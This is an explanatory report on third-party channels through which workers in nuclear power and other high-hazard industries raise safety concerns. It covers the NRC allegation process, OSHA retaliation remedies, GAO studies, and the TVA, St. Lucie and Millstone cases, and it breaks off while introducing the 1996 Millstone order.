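# Third-party channels for raising safety concerns in high-hazard industries, and their use for AI developers

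## What a third-party safety channel is and how it differs from a company hotline

A third-party safety channel lets workers take a safety concern to someone outside their employer's chain of command. The recipient may be a government regulator, a contractor hired to receive concerns, an ombudsman, a council of mediators, or an agency such as NASA that collects reports but does not punish anyone. Nuclear power, oil, aviation and rail have all used such channels. Workers close to the equipment often learn of a hazard before senior managers or inspectors do, but they depend on those managers for their jobs. Whether to use such channels is now also a question for companies that develop advanced AI, whose staff may see a danger well before any outsider can.

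Many employers also run hotlines, and some carry an outside vendor's name, which makes them easy to confuse with third-party channels. Following a single concern through each shows how they differ.

### One concern, four routes

Suppose a maintenance technician at an American nuclear plant finds a colleague's signature on the record of a valve test that nobody carried out. The valve may work, but she cannot know that without the test.

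She would ordinarily report the problem to her manager. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, encourages workers to start there. The NRC explains in its brochure for workers that the plant's operator has the primary responsibility for safety and is the party most able to ensure it. A manager can order the test the same afternoon. But he also knows who brought him the problem, decides whether anyone asks how the signature got there, and writes her next appraisal. If he pressed the crew to finish early, she is asking him to investigate his own conduct.

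She could instead go to an employee concerns programme. This is an office, usually run by the employer, that takes safety concerns outside the normal management line. Duke Energy, a US utility, has one for its nuclear sites, the *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program*, which is open to contractors as well as employees. Such an office can keep her name from her manager, but its staff work for the company, and the company still decides whether to repeat the test.

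Duke refers anyone who wants to stay anonymous to a hotline hosted by EthicsPoint, an outside provider. The technician files her report online or by telephone, and EthicsPoint sends it to Duke. She receives a report number and sets a PIN so that, after three to five business days, she can log in to check for a reply or a question.

Even when an outside vendor runs a company hotline, the reports usually go back to the company. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the employees of a client company, the hotline vendor NAVEX promises to keep each report on its own server and release it only to specific people at the company assigned to evaluate it. NAVEX's distribution rules keep a report from anyone accused in it. JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* says that most vendor-supported hotlines also send reports to the client's own hotline team, and that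 the people who talk to the reporter usually come from compliance, legal or human resources.

The technician may also go straight to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, a coordinator there convenes a review board, which can inspect or investigate, refer the matter to another agency, ask the plant's operator to review it, or decide that no action is needed. Even if the operator reviews the concern, the NRC must still complete its own evaluation and tell the technician what it concluded.

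### Five functions

Each route for raising a safety concern assigns five jobs: receiving the concern, hiding the reporter's identity, investigating, compelling a repair, and remedying retaliation (adverse treatment of a worker for raising a concern). A manager does the first and takes part in most of the others. A vendor-hosted hotline usually moves only the first job and part of the second outside the company.

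NAVEX does give reporters some protection. It commits by contract not to pursue a reporter's identity, keeps no connection logs that contain internet addresses, and strips such identifying data from online reports. But it also warns reporters to leave out details that could identify them, which the technician can't do without making her report useless. If four people had access to that file, mentioning the valve narrows the possible reporters to those four.

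The company still does the last three jobs. The vendor does not test valves, and it has no power over a manager who retaliates against the technician.

Bringing in a government agency does not put all five jobs in one pair of hands either. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence or impose a civil penalty on an employer that retaliates. It cannot give a worker her job back or order back pay. As OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* makes clear, only the Department of Labor can order those personal remedies. (OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the part of that department that investigates retaliation.)

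The table compares the main types of channel on the five functions, with the vendor-hosted hotline as a baseline. The entries describe the usual form of each type, but individual contracts and charters vary a good deal.

| Channel | Receives the concern | Hides the reporter's identity | Investigates | Compels a repair | Remedies retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted hotline | Vendor | Vendor, unless the details give the reporter away | Employer | No | No |
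| Regulator | Agency staff | Usually, with legal exceptions | Agency, or the employer at its request | Yes, through its power over the licence | Can penalise the employer; a separate agency may have to compensate the worker |
| Hired administrator | Contractor paid by the employer | As far as the contract provides | Usually the contractor | No, unless a regulator stands behind the arrangement | Can recommend a remedy |
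| Ombudsman | Ombudsman, off the record | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Informal inquiry only | No | Can help the two sides settle |
| Mediation council | Panel that includes outsiders | Within the panel, as far as the case allows | Panel, with the employer's co-operation | Only if the employer has agreed to follow its recommendations | Through a settlement |
| Neutral report collector | Agency with no enforcement role | Yes, by removing identifying details | Looks for patterns across reports | No; it can issue warnings | No |

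The ombudsman is the easiest of these to misjudge, because the title suggests an official who decides cases. Under the International Ombuds Association's practice standards, which IOA (2026) presents alongside a draft revision, an ombudsman does not make policy decisions, adjudicate, or conduct formal investigations for the organisation. The ombudsman keeps no permanent records containing confidential information, and acts on a person's problem only with their permission or in a way that protects their identity. The organisation being complained about may well pay the ombudsman's salary, but the ombudsman is independent because they report to the highest authority possible, bypassing ordinary management. An ombudsman can help the technician find out what her options are, but is poorly suited to getting the problem fixed if her employer does not want to fix it.

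### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises to withhold the name from others, whereas the recipient of an anonymous report does not know the name. Anonymity therefore protects a worker even if the recipient is careless or faces a court order, while confidentiality protects the worker only if the recipient keeps the promise and the promise covers the situation.

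The NRC accepts anonymous allegations but prefers that people give their names, so that staff can ask follow-up questions and send back their findings. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* explains this and warns anonymous callers that many of the agency's telephones display the caller's number or name, which staff may record. Vendor hotlines use the report number and PIN to let a company's investigators question a reporter they cannot identify, but only if the reporter logs in again. Otherwise, the investigators have only the original report.

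Confidentiality also has limits. Within the NRC, only staff who need to know a reporter's name are given it, and the agency says disclosure is rare. But it may release the name when public safety, a court order, or freedom-of-information law requires it, to support a hearing on an enforcement matter, and in some other cases. If the allegation involves wrongdoing, the agency can also disclose the name at its own discretion to pursue the investigation.

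A worker can keep her identity largely secret when she reports a safety problem, but she loses nearly all of that protection if she files a complaint of retaliation. An investigator can hardly ask a company why it demoted someone without naming the person. The NRC discloses the worker's name during any retaliation investigation, and normally declines to investigate if she wants to remain unnamed. OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint* says the agency does not accept anonymous complaints and will notify the employer if it proceeds with an investigation.

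### Hazards, own errors and accusations

The technician might have three quite different things to report about the same missing test, and each exposes her to a different danger.

If she reports only that the test is missing, she has named a hazard without blaming anyone, and she mostly needs someone to run the test and tell her the result. A confidential reporting route is often enough for that.

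If she skipped the test herself, she risks punishment for the error. Laws against retaliation give her limited help because they forbid an employer to punish the report but generally not the mistake. The nuclear statute also withdraws protection from an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer. According to OSHA, the employer has to raise that defence, and the evidence must show that the employee knew of the violation or acted with reckless disregard for it. An honest mistake falls outside this exception, but she could still be punished for the mistake itself. People who report their own errors need a promise about penalties, which is why NASA's aviation reporting system comes with a partial waiver of them.

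Or she might say that her supervisor told the crew to sign for tests they had not done. She is then accusing her employer of wrongdoing, and she needs an investigator who does not answer to the supervisor, records that nobody can quietly alter, and a legal remedy if the company retaliates. A neutral collector that removes every name would be almost useless to her, because the investigator needs to know who was involved. But few workers are likely to report their own mistakes to a channel that exists to build cases against people.

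### How a US retaliation complaint works

If she reports the false signature and the company fires her a month later, two agencies handle different parts of her case. The NRC deals with the valve and can also investigate whether the plant broke NRC rules against retaliation. To get her job or lost wages back, she must go to OSHA, which enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 federal statutes. These statutes differ in detail, but most of those covering high-hazard industries follow a common pattern.

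A worker claiming retaliation must first show that she engaged in protected activity, meaning conduct the statute shields. Under the nuclear law, according to OSHA, this includes telling the employer, the regulator or Congress about a suspected violation, and in some circumstances telling the news media. She does not have to be right, but she must actually believe there is a violation or hazard, and a reasonable person with her training must be able to believe it too. Her concern must also be specific. OSHA gives the example of a janitor who refused to enter parts of a plant and would say only that "it just isn't safe", which is probably too vague for protection. In another OSHA example, which is relevant to private third-party channels, a subcontractor's employee who warned the general contractor was protected where the contractor passed the information to federal regulators and this prompted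 an investigation. It is much less clear whether protection would extend to a worker who warned an outside body that told no regulator.

The next element is an adverse action, which means anything that might dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers* lists dismissal, blacklisting, threats, and reassignment that harms a worker's promotion prospects.

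The employer must also have known or suspected that the technician engaged in the protected activity, so the better a channel hides her identity, the harder it is for her to prove that the company fired her for using it. A confidential talk with an ombudsman carries the same risk, since under the IOA standards an ombudsman does not normally accept notice of claims on the organisation's behalf. The word "suspected" helps her somewhat, because a manager's correct guess is enough to meet the requirement.

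She must then show that the report led to the dismissal. Under the nuclear, aviation, rail and pipeline statutes, it only has to have been a "contributing factor", one that affected the decision in any way, alone or with others. If she had also been late for work twice, she would still win as long as the report played some part, unless the company showed by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for lateness alone. A "but for" test is much harder to meet, because she must show that she would have kept her job had she said nothing. The "motivating factor" test in several environmental laws falls between the two.

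The main differences, drawn from OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024), are large enough to decide a case:

| Field of law | Days to file | Link the worker must show | Reinstatement while the employer appeals | Worker's own federal lawsuit if the department is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 180 | Contributing factor | No | After 365 days |
| Aviation | 90 | Contributing factor | Available | No |
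| Rail | 180 | Contributing factor | Available | After 210 days |
| Pipelines | 180 | Contributing factor | Available | After 210 days |
| Clean air | 30 | Motivating factor | No | No |
| General workplace safety | 30 | But for | The department must first sue | No |

The filing period starts when the employer takes the adverse action and tells the worker about it. A technician who waits six weeks in the hope that the company will reconsider can still file under the nuclear law, but she has missed the deadline under the general workplace safety law.

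OSHA interviews the worker and, if the allegation is sufficient, assigns an investigator who represents neither side. The employer submits a written defence and each side may rebut the other, according to OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*. The worker and employer can settle at any point if OSHA approves. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, it can order reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages.

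Either side then usually has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Labor Department. The judge considers the case from the beginning. OSHA does not usually take part, and its file does not automatically enter the record, so the worker may have to prove her case again, this time against the company's lawyers. Either side can appeal the decision to the department's review board and then to a federal court of appeals. In general workplace safety cases, however, the department itself must sue in federal court if there is no settlement, and a worker whose complaint OSHA dismisses can only ask OSHA's national office to review the decision.

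A case from Oklahoma shows these elements together. According to OSHA's *Department of Labor finds New Mexico company wrongfully fired inspector* (2026), an inspector employed by Legacy Energy and Distribution found a crew installing a gas pipeline in apparent breach of federal rules. The inspector used "stop work authority" to halt the job and called in an independent testing company to check the problem. Legacy later confirmed that the concerns were valid but still fired the inspector, citing failure to follow the chain of command and to complete a probationary period. OSHA ordered reinstatement and more than $35,000 in back wages, interest and damages. Under the pipeline statute, either side had 60 days to request a hearing before a judge, and reinstatement could take effect in the meantime. In a nuclear worker's case, an objection from the employer would have suspended the reinstatement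 order.

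## The US nuclear regulator: safety allegations taken directly from workers

Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot see every hazard at the plants it licenses, so the agency depends on workers to report what inspectors miss. Unlike an ombudsman or a hotline vendor, the NRC can compel a plant's owner to fix the problem. Its records show how much that power helps the workers who report concerns.

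### From the worker's call to the closing letter

The NRC uses the word "allegation" for any unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated activity. One allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. For example, a technician who finds a signed record of a valve test that nobody carried out has at least two concerns, that the valve may not work and that somebody may have falsified the record. If her manager moves her to permanent night shifts after she reports this, possible retaliation is a third concern.

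Inspectors can check the valve, but the Office of Investigations, the NRC's law enforcement arm, handles the signature, because breaking the rules deliberately or through careless disregard counts as wrongdoing. According to *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), a summary of the office's work by the law firm Morgan Lewis, investigators confirmed that a contractor's employees had falsified calibration records for test equipment used at nuclear plants. The employees pleaded guilty, and one was barred from NRC-licensed activities for five years.

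It matters a lot for the technician whether the review board sends inspectors to look at the valve or asks the plant's owner to check it and report back. Asking the owner has practical advantages because its engineers know the valve, hold the maintenance records and can repeat the test the same day.

But management also learns from the request that somebody has complained. Even without the technician's name, a question about one valve on one date can identify her, because the maintenance crew may be very small. The NRC withholds site-by-site counts of allegations for most companies that handle nuclear materials because a company with a small workforce could more easily work out who complained.

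The plant's owner may also be investigating its own misconduct. If a supervisor told the crew to sign off on valve tests they had not done, that supervisor may help write the owner's response. The NRC has to evaluate the response before it closes the concern, but reading a company's account is a weaker check than watching someone test the valve.

The NRC should keep the technician informed while this goes on. Workers used to complain that they heard nothing, and in May 1996 the agency set deadlines for writing to them. Staff had to write within 30 days of receiving the allegation, every six months after that, and within 30 days of completing the investigation. These deadlines appear in *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), a report by GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

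*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, an older post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives the NRC's goal for resolving an allegation as 180 days. Investigations of wrongdoing and retaliation can take up to a year. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC's Office of Investigations closed 62 investigations in the fiscal year to September 2025, all within 12 months.

Someone who reports a concern anonymously gets no letter from the NRC, and the agency may be unable to act on the concern. In the third quarter of 2024, an anonymous source told the NRC that the Quad Cities plant in Illinois had a chilled work environment, one where staff hold back concerns because they fear retaliation or expect no result. The NRC found the claim too vague to evaluate and could not contact the source for more detail.

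### The NRC penalises the employer and the Labor Department compensates the worker

In 1977 the NRC took the position that it could already investigate and penalise a company for retaliating against a worker, but had no authority to compensate the worker. Congress gave the Labor Department that authority a year later, in what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The NRC issued its own rules in 1982, including 10 CFR 50.7, which forbids reactor licensees and their contractors to retaliate. The NRC calls retaliation "discrimination", a term that here does not refer to race or sex.

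Congress strengthened section 211 in 1992. It gave workers more time to file and added the "contributing factor" test. It also expressly protected workers who raised a concern with their employer without going to the government.

When a worker reports retaliation to the NRC, the agency first checks whether she has made a prima facie showing, meaning that the facts she gives support a reasonable inference that retaliation occurred. According to the NRC, only 41 per cent of retaliation concerns about reactors met this test in 2024.

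If the agency finds retaliation, the penalty depends partly on the rank of the person responsible. Under the scheme that GAO described in 1997, retaliation by senior corporate managers was a level I violation, the most severe, while retaliation by a first-line supervisor was level III.

For years the NRC seldom investigated retaliation itself. Until October 1993 it usually waited for the Labor Department's final decision, and some of those decisions came so late that the five-year limit for seeking a civil penalty had already passed. An April 1996 policy required NRC investigators to pursue every high-priority retaliation allegation without waiting for the Labor Department.

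### The two GAO studies of 1997

Representative John Dingell and Senator Joseph Lieberman had asked GAO whether the system adequately protected nuclear workers. For its study, published that March, GAO analysed cases that had completed each stage of the Labor Department's process between October 1993 and June 1996. It also interviewed ten workers who had filed retaliation complaints, eight lawyers, and officials from three companies that had faced many complaints.

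| Stage at the Labor Department | Cases | Average time at that stage | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investigation | 164 | 128 days | 22 |
| Administrative law judge | 118 | 271 days | 49 |
| Secretary of Labor's final decision | 217 | 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, 1.3 years in fiscal 1996 | 74 |

The law gave investigators 30 days for the first stage, and they met that limit in 16 per cent of cases. GAO could not work out how long a whole case took because the offices handling the first two stages kept separate databases with different case numbers.

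In 1993 the Labor Department's inspector general called the office that prepared final decisions a "burial ground". The 26 oldest cases there had waited an average of seven and a half years. The department then cleared its backlog, and a Labor official told GAO that by December 1996 the average case spent about four months in the Secretary's office.

These delays cost workers a lot of money. Some cases lasted more than five years, during which a dismissed worker might have no wages and a lawyer to pay. Even workers who won at the first stage could face a hearing before getting their jobs back. The workers GAO interviewed also doubted that the maximum fine of $100,000 a day deterred anyone. Some thought only shutting down a plant would have an effect, while others thought companies feared bad publicity more than fines. Interviews with ten people who had all filed complaints cannot show how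 common such experiences were. The evidence for the delays is stronger because it comes from the agencies' own case records.

To ease the financial burden on workers, an NRC review team had suggested that in certain cases the NRC ask the employer to maintain or restore a worker's pay and benefits until the Department of Labor made its first finding. Workers generally wanted the income but feared that companies would use the arrangement to remove them from operational duties. Employers did not want to keep paying someone whose dismissal might turn out to be justified. The NRC decided not to require these payments, but said it would count a voluntary payment in the company's favour if it later found retaliation.

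GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (September 1997), requested by Representative Joe Barton, presents the industry's side. GAO chose its interviewees after consulting the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and lawyers who defended companies in these cases. It sought out companies that had been parties to significant rulings. The officials it interviewed represented 52 of the country's 110 reactors. Choosing interviewees this way was good for collecting objections, but not for finding out what a typical plant manager thought.

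The study also reports how often workers' complaints succeeded. NRC investigators found no retaliation in 96 of the 106 cases they closed in fiscal 1996. At the Labor Department, between January 1994 and March 1997, judges recommended a ruling for the employer in 44 cases and for the worker in 7. The Secretary of Labor then reversed 11 of these recommendations in the worker's favour and one in the employer's, so workers won 17 of 51 cases, or a third. The department also approved 95 settlements over the same period, so these rulings cover only a minority of the disputes.

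Most of the managers GAO interviewed believed that few of the allegations were legitimate. Some described employees who filed a complaint to protect themselves from a layoff, or threatened to file one to get a payment. Neither the companies nor the institute had data on how often this happened. The low success rate doesn't show how many claims were baseless, because a worker with a valid claim may also lose if she cannot prove her manager's motive.

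The industry also had more concrete complaints. Two agencies could investigate the same dismissal, and if either side appealed, the Labor Department started its case again before a judge. Accused managers sometimes waited years to learn that an investigation was over, because the NRC informed the company and relied on it to tell them. Because penalties rose with the rank of the manager involved, a senior executive who stepped in to resolve a complaint could expose the company to a heavier penalty. The NRC agreed that investigations could be lengthy and that it did not ordinarily write to each person it had investigated.

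In *Saporito v. Florida Power and Light*, the Labor Department ruled that an employee could take a safety concern to the NRC and refuse to disclose it to the plant's managers. Companies also objected to this ruling, arguing that they could not protect the public from a danger nobody had told them about. The NRC at first told the Labor Department that workers should go to the regulator only as a last resort. It later said that it expected workers normally to go to their employer, but that they could come to the NRC whenever they believed it should know.

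The companies' argument is reasonable when the hazard is urgent, but requiring workers to tell management first would expose those with the most reason not to. A regulator can reduce this conflict by telling the company about the hazard without naming the worker, although the details may still identify her.

### When the whole workplace is afraid

Compensating one worker for retaliation does little for colleagues who saw it and decided to keep quiet. The NRC's policy statement of May 1996 therefore made companies responsible for maintaining a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The statement set out expectations but was not a binding rule. Some of the workers who spoke to GAO thought it inadequate because it gave the NRC no specific duties.

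The NRC also needed a way to find out whether plant workers were afraid to raise safety concerns. A research centre it had commissioned recommended mailing a survey to workers at a sample of plants, but the agency rejected the idea, partly because of the cost. NRC inspectors could interview workers, but a 1996 NRC-chartered study of the Millstone plant in Connecticut had concluded that inspectors generally understated how frightened workers were.

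In February 1997 the NRC proposed treating a change in the number of allegations as a possible warning sign. Industry officials told GAO that a plant might have many allegations either because its staff were afraid of their managers or because they felt free to speak. The number also depends on how many people work at a site and what they are doing. At the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, onsite sources made 38 allegations in 2021, while the reactors were under construction, and four in 2024.

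The NRC now uses the number of allegations at a site only to decide where to look more closely. The median reactor site had three allegations in 2024. A site with 800 to 1,000 staff gets a closer review if its onsite allegations exceed three times the median, and larger sites have a higher threshold. The review can draw on inspections and staff interviews, which show much better than the number of allegations whether workers are afraid to raise concerns.

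If the NRC concludes that workers at a site are reluctant to raise safety concerns and that this needs correction, it typically sends the company a "chilling effect letter" to make sure the company takes steps to restore their willingness to speak. In the 1990s, the agency sent these letters after the Labor Department found that a company had retaliated against a worker, and asked how the company would address the retaliation's effect on other workers. GAO reported that the NRC did little to check whether companies did what they had promised, and had no guidance on how to handle a plant that received several letters. The NRC sent no chilling effect letters in 2024.

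The NRC now offers mediation before it investigates an individual retaliation claim. Industry officials had suggested this in 1997 for cases without a significant safety issue. A neutral mediator helps the worker and employer look for a settlement, and either side can leave at any time. If they settle, the NRC does not investigate or impose a penalty. The worker may get a result much sooner, but the NRC never establishes whether the company retaliated, and the worker's colleagues may not find out.

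The agency made 18 such offers in 2024, and the parties agreed to mediate in eight cases. By mid-April 2025, one of the cases mediated in 2024 had settled and two remained open. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

### The latest figures

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. Some came from companies or NRC employees rather than from worried workers. Companies that suspected misconduct by their own staff or managers supplied 48 per cent of the concerns about wrongdoing.

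The NRC substantiated 18 per cent of the reactor concerns in its 2024 figures, against a five-year average of about 22 per cent. For companies handling nuclear materials, it substantiated 39 per cent, against a five-year average of 47 per cent, though some of the 2024 concerns were still open. These rates combine technical faults with other concerns, so they do not show how often workers were right about technical faults.

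The results for retaliation are much less encouraging for workers. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns it received in 2024. Most of those that passed its initial test for investigation were still under investigation or in mediation, so this result is interim. The NRC had closed 26 per cent of them, and in 83 per cent of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. Some of these workers may have reached a private settlement or found another job, and others may have given up.

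More recent figures cover complaints received and investigations opened, but not how many complaints the NRC upheld. The site entries in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* add up to 88 retaliation allegations that passed the initial test at operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026. Investigators opened 23 retaliation cases in fiscal 2025, up from 11 in fiscal 2021 but down from an average of 40 in the four years before the pandemic. Morgan Lewis notes that the Office of Investigations stopped reporting how many of its investigations confirmed wrongdoing, so outsiders cannot tell whether a retaliation allegation is more likely to be upheld now than in 1996.

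The NRC's fines remain small. Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 14 notices of violation with proposed civil penalties, which total $188,000 across all types of violation. A company that runs a reactor probably has more to fear from closer inspection or a public finding than from a fine.

### The chilled operations department at St. Lucie

The NRC's most recent detailed account of a chilled workplace is about St. Lucie, a two-reactor plant in Florida. Allegations from onsite sources there rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024.

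During an inspection that ended in June 2024, NRC staff interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the company's employee concerns programme. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors, and found a problem that the first 12 interviews had not revealed. Senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment, and most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command.

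The company's employee concerns staff had also missed part of the problem. They had noticed more concerns coming from operations but had seen no complaints of retaliation, while the NRC received six that year. The agency closed all six without substantiating them, and a third of the people who made them chose not to continue. So the NRC confirmed that operators were afraid to speak up, but not that managers had punished anyone for it. A law that compensates individual victims of retaliation cannot do much about that fear.

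The NRC did not send St. Lucie a chilling effect letter in 2024, even though it had substantiated the problem, but it did follow up with inspections. In December 2024 inspectors reviewed the company's corrective actions. In March 2025 they interviewed 29 people, most of them from operations, and found no new safety culture problems. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts allegations from all outside sources, lists 21 for St. Lucie in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The drop could mean that operators trust their managers again or that they have stopped raising concerns. The March interviews favour the first explanation, though they covered far fewer people than the original evaluation.

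By contrast, allegations at Palisades, in Michigan, rose from three in 2024 to eight in 2025, with six more in the first half of 2026. The increase justifies attention but does not establish that staff there are afraid.

The inspections that caught the problem at St. Lucie are part of an oversight process that the NRC is cutting back. The NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved a leaner version with streamlined inspections. If that leaves inspectors less time to interview staff, the agency will have to rely more on workers willing to contact it themselves.

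## Utilities that brought in outsiders: Tennessee Valley Authority, Millstone and later practice

Inspectors at St. Lucie could establish that operators were afraid to speak, but they could not make operators trust their managers. Two American utilities that had the same problem on a much larger scale each hired an outside firm. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, did so in 1985. Northeast Utilities, whose subsidiary ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut, did so in 1997 because the NRC would not otherwise let it restart the plant's three idle reactors.

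### Quality Technology Company at Watts Bar

TVA began building the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in 1973. In 1985, when TVA was within a few months of activating the first reactor, employees began to raise safety concerns, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment for nuclear safety*. TVA hired Quality Technology Company (QTC) to interview the workforce. QTC's Employee Response Team worked at the site and kept the files containing workers' names.

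A worker could therefore describe a bad weld without TVA learning who he was. But TVA's own staff played a large part in deciding whether he was right. In October 1985, TVA's Nuclear Safety Review Staff sent QTC seven investigation reports that it had reviewed and accepted, so that QTC could prepare replies to the workers. The group also checked how the plant acted on its recommendations. In one exchange, it accepted the plant's action except on two items whose walls were thinner than the manufacturer's minimum, though still thicker than the design required. It wanted the plant to document both, and it copied its memo to QTC.

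QTC received the concern, hid the worker's identity and gave him the answer, but TVA employees had to approve that answer first. The review staff did challenge the plant over the thin walls, but a worker who distrusted TVA as a whole had little reason to trust one part of it to judge another.

By January 1986 it looked as though TVA might end QTC's contract, and the NRC began to worry about the interview files. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, issued an order that took effect immediately. Denton (1986) told QTC that the order required that the original, unedited records be preserved and prohibited their removal. It also let the NRC inspect and copy them and required five days' notice before QTC gave up custody. His only explanation of the dispute was that TVA and QTC were still negotiating contractual matters.

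When the NRC issued the order, little had been settled about the records, and QTC and TVA had only a verbal agreement to preserve the originals. In a letter that April, Quality Technology Company (1986) told the NRC that the two sides had since reached an agreement. QTC also maintained that it owned the confidential files, that the NRC agreed on this, and that it could take the files away once the NRC had finished copying them.

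Meanwhile, press reports gave workers reasons to worry. A newspaper had quoted an official saying the method of protecting workers' identities "has yet to be worked out", and a television station had reported that the NRC might hand minor complaints to TVA. QTC warned that giving TVA anything more than edited records would destroy the programme's confidentiality. It also wrote that it hoped some "rather egregious concerns" would now be investigated, which suggests it did not think TVA had dealt with them.

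Workers had given their names to QTC on the understanding that TVA would not see them. Once the contract was in doubt, keeping that promise depended on who owned the filing cabinets and on an emergency order from a regulator. TVA decided to end the contract, and people were still objecting years later. The NRC replied to a July 1992 letter about the decision, saying it would continue to monitor allegations from former TVA employees, and has since made that reply public (NRC, 2024).

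### TVA takes the concerns back

TVA's manager of nuclear power set up an internal task group to evaluate every concern that employees had filed before 1 February 1986. A new in-house employee concerns programme handled later ones. The task group's total of more than 5,800 concerns covers TVA's whole nuclear division, so it is larger than the number QTC collected at Watts Bar.

The evaluators grouped similar concerns into issues and put each issue into one of five classes:

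- Class A: the evaluators could not verify the claim.
- Class B: the claim was true but described nothing that needed correcting.
- Class C: the claim described a real problem, but TVA had begun to correct it before the evaluation.
- Class D: the claim described a real problem, and the evaluation led to a correction.
- Class E: the evaluators found a problem that no employee had raised.

The scheme at least distinguished unproven issues from harmless ones. Class C is harder to interpret, because a manager might have started a repair only after hearing of a complaint. Counting only class D issues would therefore understate how often workers prompted a correction.

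TVA's *Employment*, one of the task group's many reports, shows that when an employer invites its whole workforce to complain, many of the complaints are not about safety. It covers 254 concerns, most of them from Watts Bar. Seventy-three people said that TVA promoted salaried staff unfairly, and 50 said that it handled layoffs unfairly. Ten objected that TVA had hired former NRC officials. The evaluators concluded that TVA had handled layoffs properly, with a few exceptions. They found a widespread belief that there was favouritism in promotions but little evidence to prove or disprove it, partly because managers had not always documented their choices. TVA responded by training managers in selection and having boards review and record promotions.

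These employment complaints made up only about 4 per cent of the total, and the other reports dealt with subjects such as welding, construction and quality assurance. The technical answers could be brief. TVA's *Vendor Weld Quality* covers three concerns, which together claimed that suppliers' welds were worse than TVA's own and that nobody inspected them on site. The evaluators recommended no corrective action, reasoning that inspections against the contract requirements already covered those welds. They may well have been right, but a worker who doubted the inspections would not have found this very reassuring, and he no longer had an outsider to raise it with.

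The task group sent claims of intimidation, harassment and wrongdoing to TVA's Inspector General, who was to publish a separate report. This removed the claims from the nuclear managers' control but kept them within TVA.

TVA acted on what its workers had said. According to Electricity Forum, their concerns led to 11 years of reassessment and upgrades on the first Watts Bar reactor. The interviews brought out problems that TVA had not dealt with when it was only months from starting the plant. This work did not necessarily make workers feel safer about raising the next problem, and TVA's later history is discouraging on that point.

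### TVA's later retaliation cases

In 2016, when the second Watts Bar reactor was about to start, TVA again had to explain what it had done about a chilled work environment at the plant. Two years later it dismissed Beth Wetzel, a nuclear engineer.

Insurance Journal gives the Labor Department's account of her case. Between 2016 and 2018, Wetzel filed a series of nuclear safety complaints with her supervisor and the NRC, some about alleged breaches of worker fatigue rules. The supervisor then filed her own complaint, claiming that Wetzel and others who had reported safety concerns were creating a hostile work environment. A TVA in-house lawyer investigated and asked Wetzel for her opinion of the supervisor. Wetzel replied that the supervisor was "too young" to be a director and could be "vindictive". In October 2018, TVA fired Wetzel for insubordination, citing her negative remarks about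 the supervisor.

The Labor Department decided that Wetzel had properly raised safety concerns and given honest answers in the investigation, and that TVA had punished her for taking part in it. It ordered TVA to give her the job back and pay her more than $200,000. TVA disagreed and said it would appeal.

The NRC reached a similar conclusion in 2020. It found that Joseph Shea, a TVA vice president, had played a significant part in the dismissal and had acted intentionally, and it banned him from NRC-licensed activities for five years. TVA again disagreed. According to Insurance Journal, its spokesman said TVA had investigated the same events and had not reached the same conclusion. Shea remained an executive but no longer oversaw nuclear regulatory affairs.

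TVA disputed both findings, so they should not be read as final judgments. But nobody seems to have disputed that Wetzel gave her opinion because a company lawyer asked for it, and that TVA then used the opinion as its reason for firing her. Workers at Watts Bar in 1985 had at least been able to talk to someone who would not give TVA their names.

An OSHA order against TVA illustrates the same danger. Valentic, in *Tennessee Valley Authority Must Reinstate Former Employee*, reports that a worker raised nuclear safety concerns and later took part in an investigation by TVA's general counsel into a chilled work environment. TVA put the worker on leave and then dismissed them. OSHA ordered reinstatement, $123,460 in back wages and interest, and $33,835 in damages. OSHA did not name the worker, who may be Wetzel, so this may not be a second case. At the time of the Labor Department's ruling,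 however, Wetzel was the fourth member of TVA's nuclear oversight staff in a year to claim retaliation.

### Millstone and the order of October 1996

Northeast Utilities' own reviewers had been warning about Millstone since 1991, reporting that managers failed to fix known problems and tended to punish people who raised them. Another internal review, in January 1996, concluded that the company's employee concerns programme was still ineffective. Workers had been going to the NRC instead, making an average of 42 allegations a year. The NRC investigated many of these and cited the company for violations, but managers went on treating workers in much the same way.

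The company shut down the three reactors between November 1995 and March 1996, the first for routine refuelling and the other two because of faulty safety equipment. In June the NRC put all three in its most serious watch-list category, so none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. In August it ordered an independent check of the plant's design. In October its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) addressed the treatment of employees.

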